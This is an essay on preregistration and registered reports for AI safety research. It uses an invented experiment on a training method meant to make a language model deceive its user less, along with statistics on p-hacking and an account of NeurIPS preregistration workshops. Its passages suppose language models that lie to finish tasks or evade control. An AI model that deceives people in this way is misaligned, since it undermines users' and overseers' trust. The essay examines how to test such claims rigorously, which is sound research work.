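# Preregistration and registered reports for AI safety research claims

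## What preregistration is and which errors it is meant to prevent

Preregistration is the practice of publishing a study's hypotheses, methods and planned analysis before anyone has seen the results. The researcher deposits the plan in a public registry, which keeps a dated copy so that readers can later compare the finished paper with it. Medicine adopted the practice first. ClinicalTrials.gov, the largest registry, opened in 2000 and now has over half a million entries. Psychology and the neighbouring social sciences followed after it became clear that many of their published findings could not be replicated. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, calls on conferences, journals and funders to make preregistration standard for behavioural experiments on AI systems.

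AI safety research tries to find out whether AI systems will deceive people, evade control or do other serious harm, and how to stop them. Much of it is experimental, and the test that would settle a claim often comes years after the paper. Until then readers have little besides the paper to go on, so it matters whether a method that does nothing could easily have produced the same result. Preregistration is meant to prevent errors that make an ineffective method appear to work.

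Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues (2017), in *The Preregistration Revolution*, define preregistration as "committing to analytic steps without advance knowledge of the research outcomes". *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations* adds a duty to report every planned analysis, including those that produced no useful result.

A registered report adds peer review to preregistration. Researchers send their introduction, methods and analysis plan to a journal before running the study, so reviewers can criticise the plan while it can still change. If the plan satisfies them, the journal gives in-principle acceptance, a promise to publish whatever the result, provided the researchers follow the approved plan. After the study, the reviewers assess only how well the team carried it out. Thompson (2024), in *Preregistration and Registered Reports*, traces the idea to a parapsychology journal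 in 1976 and dates its introduction at the journal *Cortex* to 2012. More than 300 journals now offer the format.

Both practices rest on the difference between confirmatory analysis, which tests a hypothesis fixed in advance, and exploratory analysis, which searches data for hypotheses. Science needs both, and Nosek and colleagues insist that preregistration favours neither; its purpose is to make clear which is which. The error is to find a pattern in some data and then treat the same data as a test of it.

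Registrations also differ in how much they fix in advance. *The preregistration revolution needs to distinguish between predictions and analyses*, a reply to Nosek and colleagues, separates registering a theoretical prediction from registering an analysis plan. A team could register the prediction that its method will lower deception and still be free to measure deception however it likes. Most of the protection against chance findings therefore has to come from the analysis plan.

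### An invented experiment

Suppose a team claims that its training method makes a language model deceive its user less often. The team trains one copy of a model with the method and leaves another copy alone. It tests both in several hundred conversations in which a lie would help the model finish its task, and a grader marks each conversation as deceptive or honest. The trained copy deceives less often, but the difference may not be real.

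The usual answer is a p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if the method did nothing. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as statistically significant, so a useless method should pass one time in twenty. That figure holds only if the team planned a single test and ran it. In practice, the team has many choices to make. Vaccaro's list for experiments of this kind includes the model and version, the wording of the prompt, the temperature (a setting for how random the model's output is), the number of retries, and the rule for turning free text into a score. The team must also decide what to do when the model declines to answer. It could count the refusal as honest, count it as evasive, try again, or throw the conversation out, and each of these is defensible.

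Methodologists call such choices researcher degrees of freedom. P-hacking means trying analyses until one is significant and reporting that one. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) measured how p-hacking changes the 5% figure. They generated 15,000 samples of pure noise, with 20 observations in each of two groups, and counted how often at least one permitted analysis was significant. The middle column of the table gives a counterpart for the deception experiment.

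| Choice in the simulation | Counterpart in the deception experiment | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Report either of two related measures, or their average | Two ways of scoring deception | 9.5% |
| Add 10 observations per group if the first test fails | Run more conversations after a look at the result | 7.7% |
| Adjust for gender, or let the effect differ by gender, or neither | The same with the topic of the conversation | 11.7% |
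| Run three conditions and report any two, or all | Three strengths of training | 12.6% |
| The first two together | | 14.4% |
| The first three together | | 30.9% |
| All four | | 60.7% |

So four ordinary choices raise a nominal 5% false-positive rate to about 61%. Simmons and colleagues also demonstrated the problem with an experiment. They played undergraduates either "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles or an instrumental track, and reported that the Beatles listeners were nearly a year and a half younger, according to their dates of birth (p = .040). Every figure was true, but the report was incomplete. In a fuller account, they disclosed that they had tested 34 students rather than 20, used a third song, asked a dozen questions, and checked the results after every ten or so participants. Without an adjustment for the age of the student's father, the p-value was .33.

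Replication Index's *Estimating the False Discovery Risk of Psychology Science* (2022) recounts that many later articles cited this work to suggest that psychology's literature has a high rate of false positives. The simulation can't support that conclusion because it gives the error rate for a researcher who uses all four freedoms every time, and doesn't show how many researchers do.

### The garden of forking paths

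In *The garden of forking paths*, Gelman and Loken (2013) argue that a researcher who runs only one analysis may be no safer from false positives than one who tries several. Let y be the data and φ the decisions about exclusions, coding and comparisons. A preregistered test is T(y; φ), with φ settled beforehand. Gelman and Loken think researchers commonly run T(y; φ(y)), a single test whose details depend on the data. A p-value depends on what would happen under other possible data, so the analyses the researcher would have run on those data count too.

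One of their examples is a study which reported that women at peak fertility were more likely to wear red or pink. The researchers combined the two colours, but a pattern in only red or only pink would also have fit the theory. They compared days 6 to 14 of the cycle, which they defined as peak fertility, with all other days, while another team, in the same journal in the same year, compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25. Researchers can make such choices without deliberately searching for a positive result, because each choice can feel like the only sensible one given the data they see.

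The deception experiment could easily go the same way. Suppose the overall gap is weak, but the trained model lies much less in conversations about money. The team reasons that this makes sense because those conversations offer the most to gain from lying. If the gap had appeared in medical conversations instead, the team would have reasoned that models already get the most honesty training in medicine, which gives the new method more to build on. The team runs only one test either way, but the p-value doesn't mean what it should because the choice of test depended on the data.

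Gelman and Loken say preregistration hardly seems possible for most of their own research, because their most important hypotheses came from looking at the data. Where new data are easy to get, though, they suggest pairing each exploratory study with a preregistered replication. They cite a team, including Nosek, that found a strong relationship between political attitudes and perceptual judgment and then repeated the experiment with a fixed protocol before publishing. The team estimated that the replication had a better than 99% chance of reaching significance, but the result was not significant (p = .59).

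HARKing, short for hypothesising after the results are known, means presenting an explanation developed after seeing the results as though it had been predicted. It need not be dishonest. Nosek and colleagues attribute much of it to hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once one knows it, and they note that people can sincerely misremember what they predicted. Vague predictions make the problem worse. In their example, a researcher predicts that a treatment will "improve health", measures five outcomes, and then decides that the one that improved was the one that really mattered. A prediction that an intervention "lowers deception" is about as vague. A dated record of the primary outcome, the one measure that decides whether the hypothesis stands, removes the ambiguity, as long as researchers don't quietly report a different one (outcome switching).

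Selective publication affects which results are reported, rather than how they are analyzed. Nosek and colleagues cite a comparison of preregistered studies with the resulting papers, which found that 40% of the papers left out at least one experimental condition and 70% left out at least one outcome variable. The papers included 96% of the consistently significant findings but omitted 65% of the null ones. Registration made those omissions visible but did not prevent them. It also cannot make a journal publish an uninteresting result, which is why Thompson credits preregistration with addressing p-hacking and HARKing, but only registered reports with addressing publication bias as well.

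### What selection does to the odds

Suppose one in five training methods of this sort works, so the prior probability is 20%, and the test has 80% power, meaning that a method that works passes four times in five. Out of 100 such methods, 20 work, and 16 of those pass. The other 80 do nothing, but 4 of them (5%) pass by luck. Since 16 of the 20 passes are genuine, passing a single test committed to in advance raises the probability that a method works from 20% to 80%.

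Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, gives the general formula. R is the ratio of true to false hypotheses among those under test (here 20 to 80, or 0.25), α is the significance threshold and β is the chance of missing a real effect:

$$P(\text{true} \mid \text{significant}) = \frac{(1-\beta)R}{R - \beta R + \alpha} = \frac{0.2}{0.25} = 0.8$$

Now suppose the team runs 20 independent variants of the experiment, with different prompts, scoring rules and fresh conversations each time, and reports the best. If the method does nothing, the chance that at least one variant passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If the method works, at least one pass is practically certain. Out of 100 methods, all 20 working ones produce a publishable result, and so do about 51 of the 80 useless ones. The probability that a method with a publishable result works is therefore 20 out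 of 71, or 28%. That is only slightly higher than the reader's initial 20%, though the paper may look just like the one that justified 80%.

Ioannidis derived the same result for several teams working on one question when only successes get attention. He also cited AI methods in 2005 as an example of a field where analysis was still experimental and researchers reported only the "best" results.

The 28% depends on two assumptions. The first is that the variants are independent. If they reuse the same conversations, their results will tend to agree, and the false-positive rate will be lower than 64%. The second is that all 20 variants test a single claim. The probability falls because a success on any variant is counted as a success for the one method. If each variant were a separate method with its own 20% chance of working, any significant result among them would still have an 80% chance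 of being real.

It also comes from silence about the other 19. Had the team reported all 20 variants and one success, nobody would put the probability at 28%. A method that works, tested at 80% power, should pass about 16 times out of 20, and one pass is just what a useless method would produce on average. Nosek and colleagues make a similar point about a laboratory that registers every experiment and gets one positive result in 20 tries. Each registration may be impeccable and the positive result may still be luck, so the full count has to be public. (A different remedy, multiverse analysis, is to run every reasonable combination of choices and report them all.)

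### Why the decisive test comes late

Researchers who doubt the Beatles result or the deception result can soon repeat the experiment, and the deception experiment is probably faster to repeat. But repeating it only checks whether the method lowered the score on this model in these conversations. The claim people care about is usually broader, for two reasons.

The harmful behaviour may be rare. Suppose the worry is a deception that occurs once in 100,000 ordinary conversations. To be 95% confident that the rate is below that, a team would need about 300,000 realistic, correctly graded conversations without a single case. Hardly anyone will do this for each new method. Researchers instead build situations that tempt the model to lie and measure how often it does. They may learn only after long use whether a drop in provoked lying goes along with a drop in the rare, unprovoked kind.

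The claim also often concerns models that the researchers do not have. A method for reducing deception, for example, matters most for later systems that are more capable than today's and may be able to deceive in ways the grader would miss. Researchers can test only the models available to them, so until those later systems exist, applying the results to them is extrapolation, even if the experiment was well run.

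Preregistration does not shorten this wait. It helps with the part of the claim that someone can check now, where the difference between 80% and 28% is large. It also does not make a poor measure valid. Thompson lists the quality of the study design, and the link from theory to experiment, among the problems that preregistration does not fix. If the grader catches false statements but misses misleading omissions, and training has taught the model to omit, the team could register everything, run one test, report it faithfully and still get a significant result. The 80% would then be the probability that the method lowers the score. A reader who thinks there is a 50% chance that a lower score means less deception should put the claim about deception closer to 40%. Reviewers of a registered report might well object to the grader before the study began, which is an advantage of that format, but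 they too would be judging it without having seen the later model.

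## The case for registering AI safety experiments in advance

Long before study registries existed, philosophers argued about whether it matters when a scientist makes a claim. In the 1840s William Whewell held that a theory which correctly predicts a surprising result can't have done so by luck. John Stuart Mill answered that such successes were good for impressing "the ignorant vulgar". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes Whewell's position as predictivism, the view that evidence supports a hypothesis more strongly if the hypothesis predicted it than if someone built the hypothesis to fit it, which is called accommodation.

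Mill had a point, because if a trained model deceives in 20% of conversations and an untrained one in 30%, those figures are the same whether or not the team predicted them. John Maynard Keynes thought the special virtue of prediction was "altogether imaginary". He argued that people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some other reason for it, which supplies the extra support.

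The strictest predictivists say that evidence used in building a hypothesis gives it no support. Ronald Giere argued that such facts "had no chance of refuting the hypothesis". Colin Howson replied with a counterexample. Suppose someone draws many tickets from an urn of black and white tickets, putting each one back, and finds that 60% are black. The hypothesis that about 60% of the tickets in the urn are black comes straight from the data, and the data support it very well. Choi, in *Preregistration and Predictivism*, thinks Nosek and colleagues lean towards the strict view, and advises advocates of preregistration to give it up because a weaker view is enough for their case.

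On the weaker view, a successful prediction matters because it is a sign of something else. In *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*, Maher (1988) imagines two people predicting the last of 100 coin flips. Adel watches 99 flips, recites the results, and adds that the hundredth will be heads. Peter names all 100 results before the first flip and is right about the first 99. They now hold the same theory with the same evidence for it, yet almost anyone would trust only Peter about the last flip. The probability of guessing 99 flips correctly by luck is (1/2)⁹⁹, or about one in 6 × 10²⁹. Even a reader who initially thought there was a one-in-a-billion chance that Peter could foresee coin flips should now believe that he can.

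Choi points out that this kind of inference needs a laboratory's failures as well as its successes. The reliability of a laboratory's method of generating hypotheses is the share of them that turn out true, and nobody can estimate that share if the laboratory publishes only its successes. Its registrations give a fairer sample. Choi also adapts an example from Marc Lange, in which a paper reports 20 coin flips that alternate perfectly between heads and tails. A reader would confidently predict the next flip. But the registration lists 35 flips, and deleting the right 15 from an ordinary sequence can leave a perfect alternation. A paper on deception could mislead in the same way by reporting only the 20 topics, out of 35 in the plan, on which the trained model lied less.

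### Severe tests

Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, argues that prediction is appealing because it can test a hypothesis severely. A hypothesis has passed a severe test if it would very probably have failed had it been false. This definition doesn't require the hypothesis to come before the data. For example, when a teacher calculates a class's average exam score, the claim about the average comes entirely from the data. It has still passed the most severe test possible, because a wrong average would not fit those scores.

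The timing of a hypothesis starts to matter when researchers search through many results. One of Mayo's cases is a study that compared many experiences of infancy, such as nursing and toilet training, with many later traits, such as nail biting, and found several high correlations. Chance alone would probably produce some high correlations among so many pairs, so the ones an investigator picks out afterwards have not passed a severe test. Rubin (2025) counts p-hacking among what Mayo calls "biasing selection effects", so the best of the 20 variants of the deception experiment would not have passed a severe test either.

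Readers of a finished paper usually can't see which other tests the team tried. Lakens (2019), in *The value of preregistration for psychological science*, therefore describes the purpose of preregistration as letting other people judge how severe a test was, meaning how capable it was of proving the prediction wrong. If a team plans one test and runs only that test, the test is equally severe whether or not the team told anyone the plan, but outsiders can't know this without a record.

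Severity also explains why a plan should leave room for repairs. During the eclipse of 1919, astronomers photographed stars near the sun to test Einstein's prediction that its gravity would bend their light. Two sets of photographs matched his prediction and another, from Sobral in Brazil, did not. The astronomers discarded that set because they concluded that the sun's heat had damaged a mirror. *Preregistration has a socio-epistemological and a logical rationale* (2026) uses the episode to argue that the same data can both suggest an explanation and test it severely, though at least one historian doubts that the case against the mirror was so strong. Similarly, an AI safety team that finds its grader has marked every French conversation as honest ought to fix the grader.

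In *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?*, Maziarz reports Rubin's objection that a registration helps outsiders judge severity only if it allows no deviations. That seems too strict. If the team discloses the change, readers can at least decide whether the French conversations justified it. But they are then relying on the team's argument instead of a plan fixed in advance, and after ten such changes little of the original plan remains.

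### Claims that wait years for a test

A dated plan is especially useful in AI safety because years may pass before a claim is put to the test. Suppose a team reports in 2026 that its training method reduces deception, and in 2028 someone tries the method on a much more capable model and finds no effect. Without a plan, the team could reply that it only meant models of the earlier size, that the new test used longer conversations, or that by "deception" it meant false statements, while the new grader also counts omissions. Any of these may be true, but then it is hard to say what result in 2028 would have counted against the 2026 paper.

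John Worrall's version of predictivism helps show what is wrong with the first reply. Researchers often use data to fix a quantity that their theory leaves open. Worrall argues that those data support the completed theory only for someone who already accepts its core. The team now says that the method works on models up to a certain size, and it took that size from the failure. People who already believed in the method have learned where it stops working, but nobody else has gained a reason to believe in it. If the team had written down the limit in 2026, a success below it and a failure above it would both have been correct predictions.

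A dated plan also guards against HARKing, or hypothesizing after the results are known. *State of the field*, a survey of work on novel prediction, considers a scientist who fits her theory to known results and then claims it predicted them. It suggests that this seems wrong because she is pretending to have more support for her theory than she does. If the training method happens to work in 2028, readers can check the plan to see whether the team predicted that, provided the plan names the models the claim covers and the measure that will decide whether it holds.

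Finnur Dellsén has argued that researchers who have committed themselves to a prediction have a motive to massage any data that would refute it, while researchers who are still looking for a hypothesis can accept whatever the data show. A company that has announced that its safety method will work on its next model would have a very strong motive. Choi replies that a registered plan removes much of the opportunity to massage the data by fixing the sample and the analysis in advance. Having another team run the deciding test would remove more of it.

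### Cheap experiments with many settings

Most of this would apply to any science, but Vaccaro argues that experiments on AI agents need registration more than experiments on people do. She lists 31 researcher degrees of freedom in seven groups. The last column of the table gives an example from the deception experiment for each group.

| Group | Choices on the list | How a team could tilt the result |
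|---|---|---|
| Agent selection | Model family; version; settings such as temperature; inference budget (how many tokens, turns or minutes the model gets); fine-tuned or base model | Give the trained copy more room to think |
| Scaffolding and environment | Memory; tools and sandbox; whether instructions go in the system or user message; number and roles of agents; timing and batching of requests | Clear the memory between conversations only if that widens the gap |
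| Prompt engineering | Wording; examples in the prompt; length of context; retrieved documents; order of instructions | Reword the temptation to lie until a gap appears |
| Experimental design | Tasks; scenarios; number of samples per condition | Drop the medical conversations |
| Response processing | Coding of answers; refusals; validity criteria; retries | Retry refusals only for the untrained copy |
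| Analysis | Definition of the outcome; aggregation; statistical test; adjustments; multiple comparisons; exclusions | Count only serious lies |
| Reporting | Selective reporting; HARKing; undisclosed pilots | Leave out a model on which the method failed |

Many of these choices have no natural default. A dozen wordings, six models, four temperatures and three rules for refusals already make 864 possible experiments. Psychologists also have many choices, but they must recruit and pay participants and get ethical approval, so they could never try 864 versions. Machine learning researchers can rerun a benchmark for almost nothing, but the test questions and scoring method are usually fixed. Researchers who experiment on AI agents write the questions and choose the scoring method themselves, and another run takes seconds and costs pennies.

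Horton and colleagues, who use language models as simulated subjects in economics, draw the opposite conclusion from the low price. They write that when a run costs a dollar and takes thirty seconds, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be" of preregistering. Vaccaro answers that expense used to limit how much researchers could search, so cheap experiments need another limit.

Vaccaro also ran a simulation to see how much the results could vary. It tested for anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to shift towards a number they have just seen, which is one of the most widely replicated findings about human judgment. She combined nine models from the Gemini, OpenAI and Llama families with three system prompts, three anchor distances, three ways of delivering the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers, which gave 2,430 specifications. For each, she calculated an index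 that is zero if the anchor has no effect and typically lies between 0.3 and 0.6 in people.

The results ranged from strongly negative, where estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1. A researcher could report human-like anchoring, no anchoring or reverse anchoring by selecting among them. Reporting that the effect held in three models would be weak evidence of robustness if the researcher chose those models after seeing the results, because nine models contain 84 possible sets of three.

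Some of that spread is not error, because five of the six things that varied change the experiment itself. Only the outlier rule is a choice about analysis. Some models may really anchor while others don't. Vaccaro calls the simulation illustrative and takes no position on whether the effect is real. The simulation does show that results from a handful of chosen configurations are weak evidence about language models in general. The same limit applies to a claim that a training method "makes language models more honest."

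Machine learning researchers often rely on publishing their code instead of preregistering their experiments. Anyone can then rerun the final configuration and may well get the same result, but the code may not show how many other configurations the team tried and abandoned.

### A registration for the deception experiment

Researchers who use Vaccaro's template must state the exact version of every model, because a provider can change a model's behaviour without changing its name. They must also include the full text of every prompt, since small changes in formatting can alter the answers. If a language model grades the responses, they must fix its version and instructions and say what they will do when it refuses to grade. They must describe their pilot tests. Trying fifteen wordings before registering one is legitimate, but readers should know about it because the team may have kept the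 wording that gave the result it wanted. Teams that plan to test several models or prompts list them all beforehand and report them all afterwards. Researchers also confirm that they have not begun collecting data, although this alone can't stop a team from secretly running the experiment first.

A short registration for the invented experiment might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date | 12 October 2026, before any test conversation |
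| Claim | The training method lowers the rate at which Model A deceives its user when a lie would help it finish its task |
| Models | Model A, open weights, exact file recorded. One copy trained with the method, one left alone. One training run. Temperature 1 |
| Conversations | 480 scenarios, attached word for word. A random draw assigns 240 to each copy. Each runs once |
| Pilot history | Fifteen wordings tried on a smaller model and three on Model A. The team kept the one that produced most lies in the untrained model. No pilot scenario appears in the test |
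| Judge | Judge Model, version 2.1, with the attached instructions. Two people, unaware of which copy produced which conversation, also grade a random 100. If the judge agrees with them on fewer than 90, the result is exploratory |
| Refusals | Count as honest, with no retries. If the trained copy refuses at least 10 percentage points more often, the claim fails |
| Primary outcome and test | Share of conversations marked deceptive. One-sided test of two proportions. The claim passes if p < 0.05 |
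| Exploratory | Differences by topic, length of conversation or seriousness of the lie |
| Later prediction | The same method will lower deception in the first open-weight successor to Model A released after 1 January 2027. The team's confidence is 60% |
| Settling test | By 31 December 2027 another team trains one copy of the successor, leaves one alone, and gives each 1,000 new scenarios. Same outcome, judge, human check, refusal rule and test. If the claim does not pass, the prediction has failed |
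| No verdict | No successor by 30 June 2027, too little agreement with the human graders, or an untrained copy that deceives in fewer than 5% of conversations. The team reports the prediction as untested |

With 240 conversations for each copy, the first test has about an 80% chance of detecting a fall in deception from 30% to 20%. The rule about refusals is needed because a model could avoid lying by refusing every request. Relying on a single training run is a weakness, because the test can only show that this trained copy deceives less than the untrained one. Another run of the same method might produce a copy that doesn't, and more conversations with these two copies wouldn't reveal that.

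The later test is larger so that a failure is stronger evidence against the method. Suppose the method works only half as well on the successor, reducing deception from 30% to 25%. A test with 240 conversations per copy would detect that drop only about one time in three, so the team could reasonably blame a failure on bad luck. With 1,000 per copy, the test would detect it about four times in five.

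The list of excuses matters for a similar reason. The plan makes an exception for a successor that hardly ever lies in these scenarios, because such a model can't show whether the method works, but the team can't add further excuses once it has seen the result. The stated confidence of 60% is of little use by itself. If the laboratory registers fifty predictions like this, readers can compare its confidence with its record, which is the evidence of reliability that Maher's argument calls for. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligoric and Shah, 2026) applies registration for a later model to studies that use language models to generate or label data.

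### The call for a mandate

AI research venues do not require preregistration. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, think they should. They are concerned that policymakers have to work out which risks are real from a literature in which sound findings and flukes look alike. That literature is also growing quickly. By their count, annual publications in information and computer science rose 72%, from about 476,000 in 2019 to 819,000 in 2024. They recommend preregistration, larger samples and the publication of negative results, and they consider a preregistration mandate viable if publishing venues and reviewers agree to it. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, held workshops on preregistration in 2020 and 2021, but these attracted few submissions compared with the main conference.

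Their main warning comes from economics. In 2010 Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that economic growth falls sharply once a country's external debt passes a certain level, and governments used the finding to support spending cuts. Researchers who tried to replicate it found missing data and errors in the calculations. Preregistration would not have prevented a miscalculation, so the case supports open data more than it supports preregistration. But it shows that governments may act on a result long before anyone has checked it properly, and they are likely to be tempted to do the same with AI safety claims.

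Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams also suggest a narrower mandate covering at least the research that governments use to make policy. That seems easier to defend, since it would leave most exploratory work alone and apply where a false claim could do the most damage. Still, a survey they cite found that preregistration can make projects longer and more stressful, although the researchers who had used it recommended it overall.

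Vaccaro wants funders to consider making registration a condition of their grants, as they already do for clinical trials. At a minimum, she wants conference and journal authors to say whether they registered a study and, if not, why. Someone would also have to compare the plans with the papers. Choi defends preregistration on principle but calls the evidence that it works in practice contentious. Choi compares it to a machine for detecting extra votes in an election, which we can be sure would be worth having without knowing whether anyone can build one that works.

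## The case for accepting papers before the results are known

Comparing plans with papers would catch a team that had quietly changed its main measure, but it can't make a journal publish an unexciting result. In 1959 the statistician Theodore Sterling found that 97% of the articles in four psychology journals reported significant support for their main hypothesis. Syed and Frankenhuis (2025), in *Improving research on developmental psychopathology with Registered Reports*, attribute such figures to publication bias. Editors and reviewers favour positive results, and authors choose what to write up with that in mind.

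Preregistration alone doesn't change that, because only the author has made a commitment. Suppose five teams each register one test of the same training method against deception and follow their plans exactly. If the method does nothing, there is a 23% chance that at least one team gets a significant result. Now suppose a journal publishes the first success, rejects the failures, and rejects later successes as no longer new. With the same 20% prior and 80% power as before, a reader who knows how the journal chooses should put the probability that the method works at about 52%. A success from a single registered test would have justified 80%. If the journal had published all five papers, with one success and four failures, the probability would have been below 1%.

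A reader who searched the registry might find the other four plans. But a plan without a paper could mean that the test failed, or that the team never ran it.

### Two rounds of review

With a registered report, the journal also commits itself. At the first stage, reviewers criticise the introduction, methods and planned analysis, and the team revises them until everyone is satisfied. Reviewers of the deception experiment would probably ask for several training runs instead of one, and for a grader that catches misleading omissions. The team could still make both changes at this stage.

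The journal then gives in-principle acceptance, and the team runs the study. If something goes wrong, such as a provider withdrawing the model meant to grade the conversations, the team writes to the editor. Syed and Frankenhuis explain that the editor can approve a change, send it back to the reviewers or, if it is serious enough, withdraw the acceptance.

At the second stage, the team adds its results and discussion. The reviewers check that the team carried out the plan competently and explained any departures. They can no longer ask for a different design, and they can't reject the paper for showing little difference, such as the trained copy lying in 29% of conversations and the untrained one in 30%.

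Syed and Frankenhuis cite evidence that reviewers of ordinary preregistered papers rarely look at the registration, and that authors often depart from it without saying so. Reviewers of a registered report have already examined the plan in detail before the second check, so they are more likely to notice a change. Positive results are also much rarer in registered reports than in ordinary papers, though the two kinds of study may differ in other ways.

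The journal's promise doesn't bind the authors, however. A team that dislikes its result can withdraw the paper or never submit the second half. Syed and Frankenhuis accept that researchers can still suppress null findings and that journals can still be biased in the plans they accept, but they think the format greatly reduces such behaviour because a null result no longer prevents publication. That is a good argument about university researchers who need papers, but it is weaker for a company that has found its safety training doesn't work, because the company wasn't keeping quiet for fear that a journal would reject the paper.

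### What machine learning tried

Machine learning researchers have tested the format on a small scale. After a trial at a 2019 computer vision conference, Bertinetto, Henriques and colleagues proposed a full pilot at NeurIPS 2020 in their paper *The pre-registration experiment* (2020). They complained that the field rewarded researchers for beating the best benchmark score, so negative results went unreported and other groups wasted time repeating the same experiments. At the pilot workshop, authors submitted a protocol without results, and reviewers judged its argument and experimental design.

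Bertinetto and colleagues published the proceedings, *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning*, in July 2021, about seven months after the workshop. The volume contains 23 completed papers. Seven of the eight proposals presented as short talks led to a paper in it. The eighth, on antagonistic agents in Markov games, may be missing for a mundane reason, but unfinished projects matter in an experiment like this. If teams lose interest after a disappointing result, selective publication returns even if editors reject nothing.

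For the second workshop, Albanie, Henriques and colleagues (2021), in *Pre-registration in a nutshell*, asked for proposals of up to five pages by 19 September. Reviewers had about a week, authors could reply in early October, and the organisers accepted ten proposals on 22 October. Authors then had until spring 2022 to submit their results for publication, and reviewers in the second round judged whether they had made "a good-faith attempt" to complete the experiments. This test is looser than checking every departure from the plan, but it was probably sensible for people who had never worked this way. At least three of the ten proposals became papers in the proceedings, according to *2nd Pre-Registration Workshop @ NeurIPS 2021, Virtual*, a page in the computer science bibliography dblp.

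In announcing the second round, Albanie and colleagues, in *The pre-registration workshop*, called the first a successful pilot and reported several requests to repeat it. They were organisers making the case for another workshop, so their verdict is hardly neutral. They did present their results, in an opening talk that NeurIPS's *Opening remarks* (2021) advertised as including a summary of positive and negative findings. The three longest contributed talks went to authors who had finished papers from the year before.

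dblp lists no edition of the NIPS Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning after 2021. The organisers don't seem to have given a public reason. The small number of submissions may have been enough to end the workshop, since one run by volunteers needs people who want to attend, and an author with a good result could usually get more credit by sending it to the main conference.

Researchers in natural language processing had even less experience of the idea. When van Miltenburg and colleagues (2021), in *Preregistering NLP research*, searched the field's main archive, they found four papers that mentioned preregistration. They recommended registered reports partly because reviewers could catch a flaw before anyone had spent money and electricity on a large experiment. They also drafted questions for researchers to answer in their plans. A team that intends to analyse a model's mistakes,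 for example, should say beforehand which errors it expects, how it will sample the outputs and how many people will judge them. A paper on deception that prints three alarming conversations would be much more informative if readers knew how the team had picked them.

*Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) proposes adapting preregistration to predictive models. One concern it raises is that researchers reuse test data without meaning to.

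### Is the field too fast?

*The Case Against Registered Reports* (Gundersen, 2021) is the most systematic attempt to argue against the format in AI, and by Gundersen's own account it failed. He found that 18 of the 20 leading AI journals encouraged authors to share code and data, but none offered registered reports. He considered six possible reasons for not offering them.

Gundersen easily answers some of the objections to registered reports in AI. His earlier survey found that 81% of papers at the top AI conferences were experimental, which counters the objection that AI research is mostly theoretical and has nothing to register. Another objection is that so many teams now work in AI that the truth will come out anyway. He responds with Ioannidis's point that competition between teams makes published findings less reliable. He also disputes the claim that AI research is already rigorous,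 because other researchers had failed to reproduce many recent results on recommender systems and had shown that several supposed improvements to image-generating networks weren't improvements. He rejects the claim that AI has no reproducibility crisis for similar reasons.

His other two replies are weaker. One objection is that registered reports mainly help beginners, whereas experienced researchers do most AI research. Gundersen replies that a field growing so quickly must contain many beginners. That is surely true, but it concedes too much, because experience doesn't protect anyone from the garden of forking paths. Experienced researchers may even be better at justifying the analysis that worked. Another objection is that psychologists invented the format for psychology's problems, while AI experiments run on deterministic computers. Gundersen replies that much AI research also involves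 people and society. He could have added that researchers can report results selectively even when their experiments are exactly repeatable.

Gundersen accepts that the format is no use for theory or exploratory work, and that the extra review takes time. Researchers who have a new idea want to publish before someone else does, and most AI conferences have one deadline and one round of review a year.

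How much the delay matters depends on the experiment. At the 2021 workshop, authors waited just under five weeks between the proposal deadline and a decision. A team that wants to spend four months training models and paying people to grade conversations could put up with that, especially if a reviewer spotted a mistake that would have ruined the four months. For a team that could run its 480 conversations this afternoon, five weeks is absurd. By the time the plan came back, the team might have run 50 other experiments, and the provider might have replaced the model. (A plan can allow for a replacement by giving a rule, such as the newest open-weight model of a certain size on the day the study starts, but it can't make the wait any shorter.)

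Registered reports and ordinary papers should be compared on total time to publication, since ordinary papers wait for reviewers too. Two rounds of review probably take longer than one, but a paper with in-principle acceptance doesn't get rejected by one journal after another. Syed and Frankenhuis say there are no good data on which route is quicker overall. They also describe a service, Peer Community in Registered Reports, that arranges reviewers before the plan arrives, which removes some of the waiting.

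Van Miltenburg and colleagues think in-principle acceptance would stop researchers worrying about being scooped. It should certainly stop them worrying that a rival's paper will get theirs rejected. But a rival who posts a result while they are waiting for approval will still get credit for being first, and that credit is a large part of what people in AI compete for.

The conference calendar looks like the easiest problem to solve. Gundersen thought that publishing a plan at a conference without its results would leave confusing loose ends. The NeurIPS workshops did more or less that, discussing plans in December and publishing the finished papers separately the next year. Gundersen ended his column by suggesting that someone submit the first registered report in AI and asking where they could send it.

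### A registry for AI safety

Aaron Scher, in *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments*, considered building a registry of research plans linked to a journal that welcomed negative and neutral results, so that an approved plan would guarantee publication. Researchers could also use the registry to see what others had already tried. He also thought that automated researchers might one day read thousands of small negative results, far more than a person could, and use them to forecast how AI systems will behave.

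He then argued himself out of it. One objection was that many projects might be badly done, and a failure by an incompetent team is almost no evidence that the idea was bad. With the earlier figures, a competent null result lowers the probability that a training method works from 20% to 5%. If half of all projects are so botched that a working method passes no more often than a useless one, a reader who can't tell which projects those are should lower the probability only to 13%.

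First-stage review addresses this fairly well, and better than a registry that accepts any plan, because reviewers can insist on a check that the experiment can detect an effect. The deception team could give its grader some conversations with planted lies, and include a third copy of the model under strict instructions to be honest. If the experiment can't tell even that copy from the untrained one, nobody should conclude anything from a null result for the training method.

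That requires capable reviewers, and Scher's next worry was that such people have better things to do, which is a serious objection in a small field. Reviewing a plan may be a better use of an expert's time than reviewing a finished paper, because the advice can still change the study. But the expert also has to review the completed study, and some of the plans they review will never get that far.

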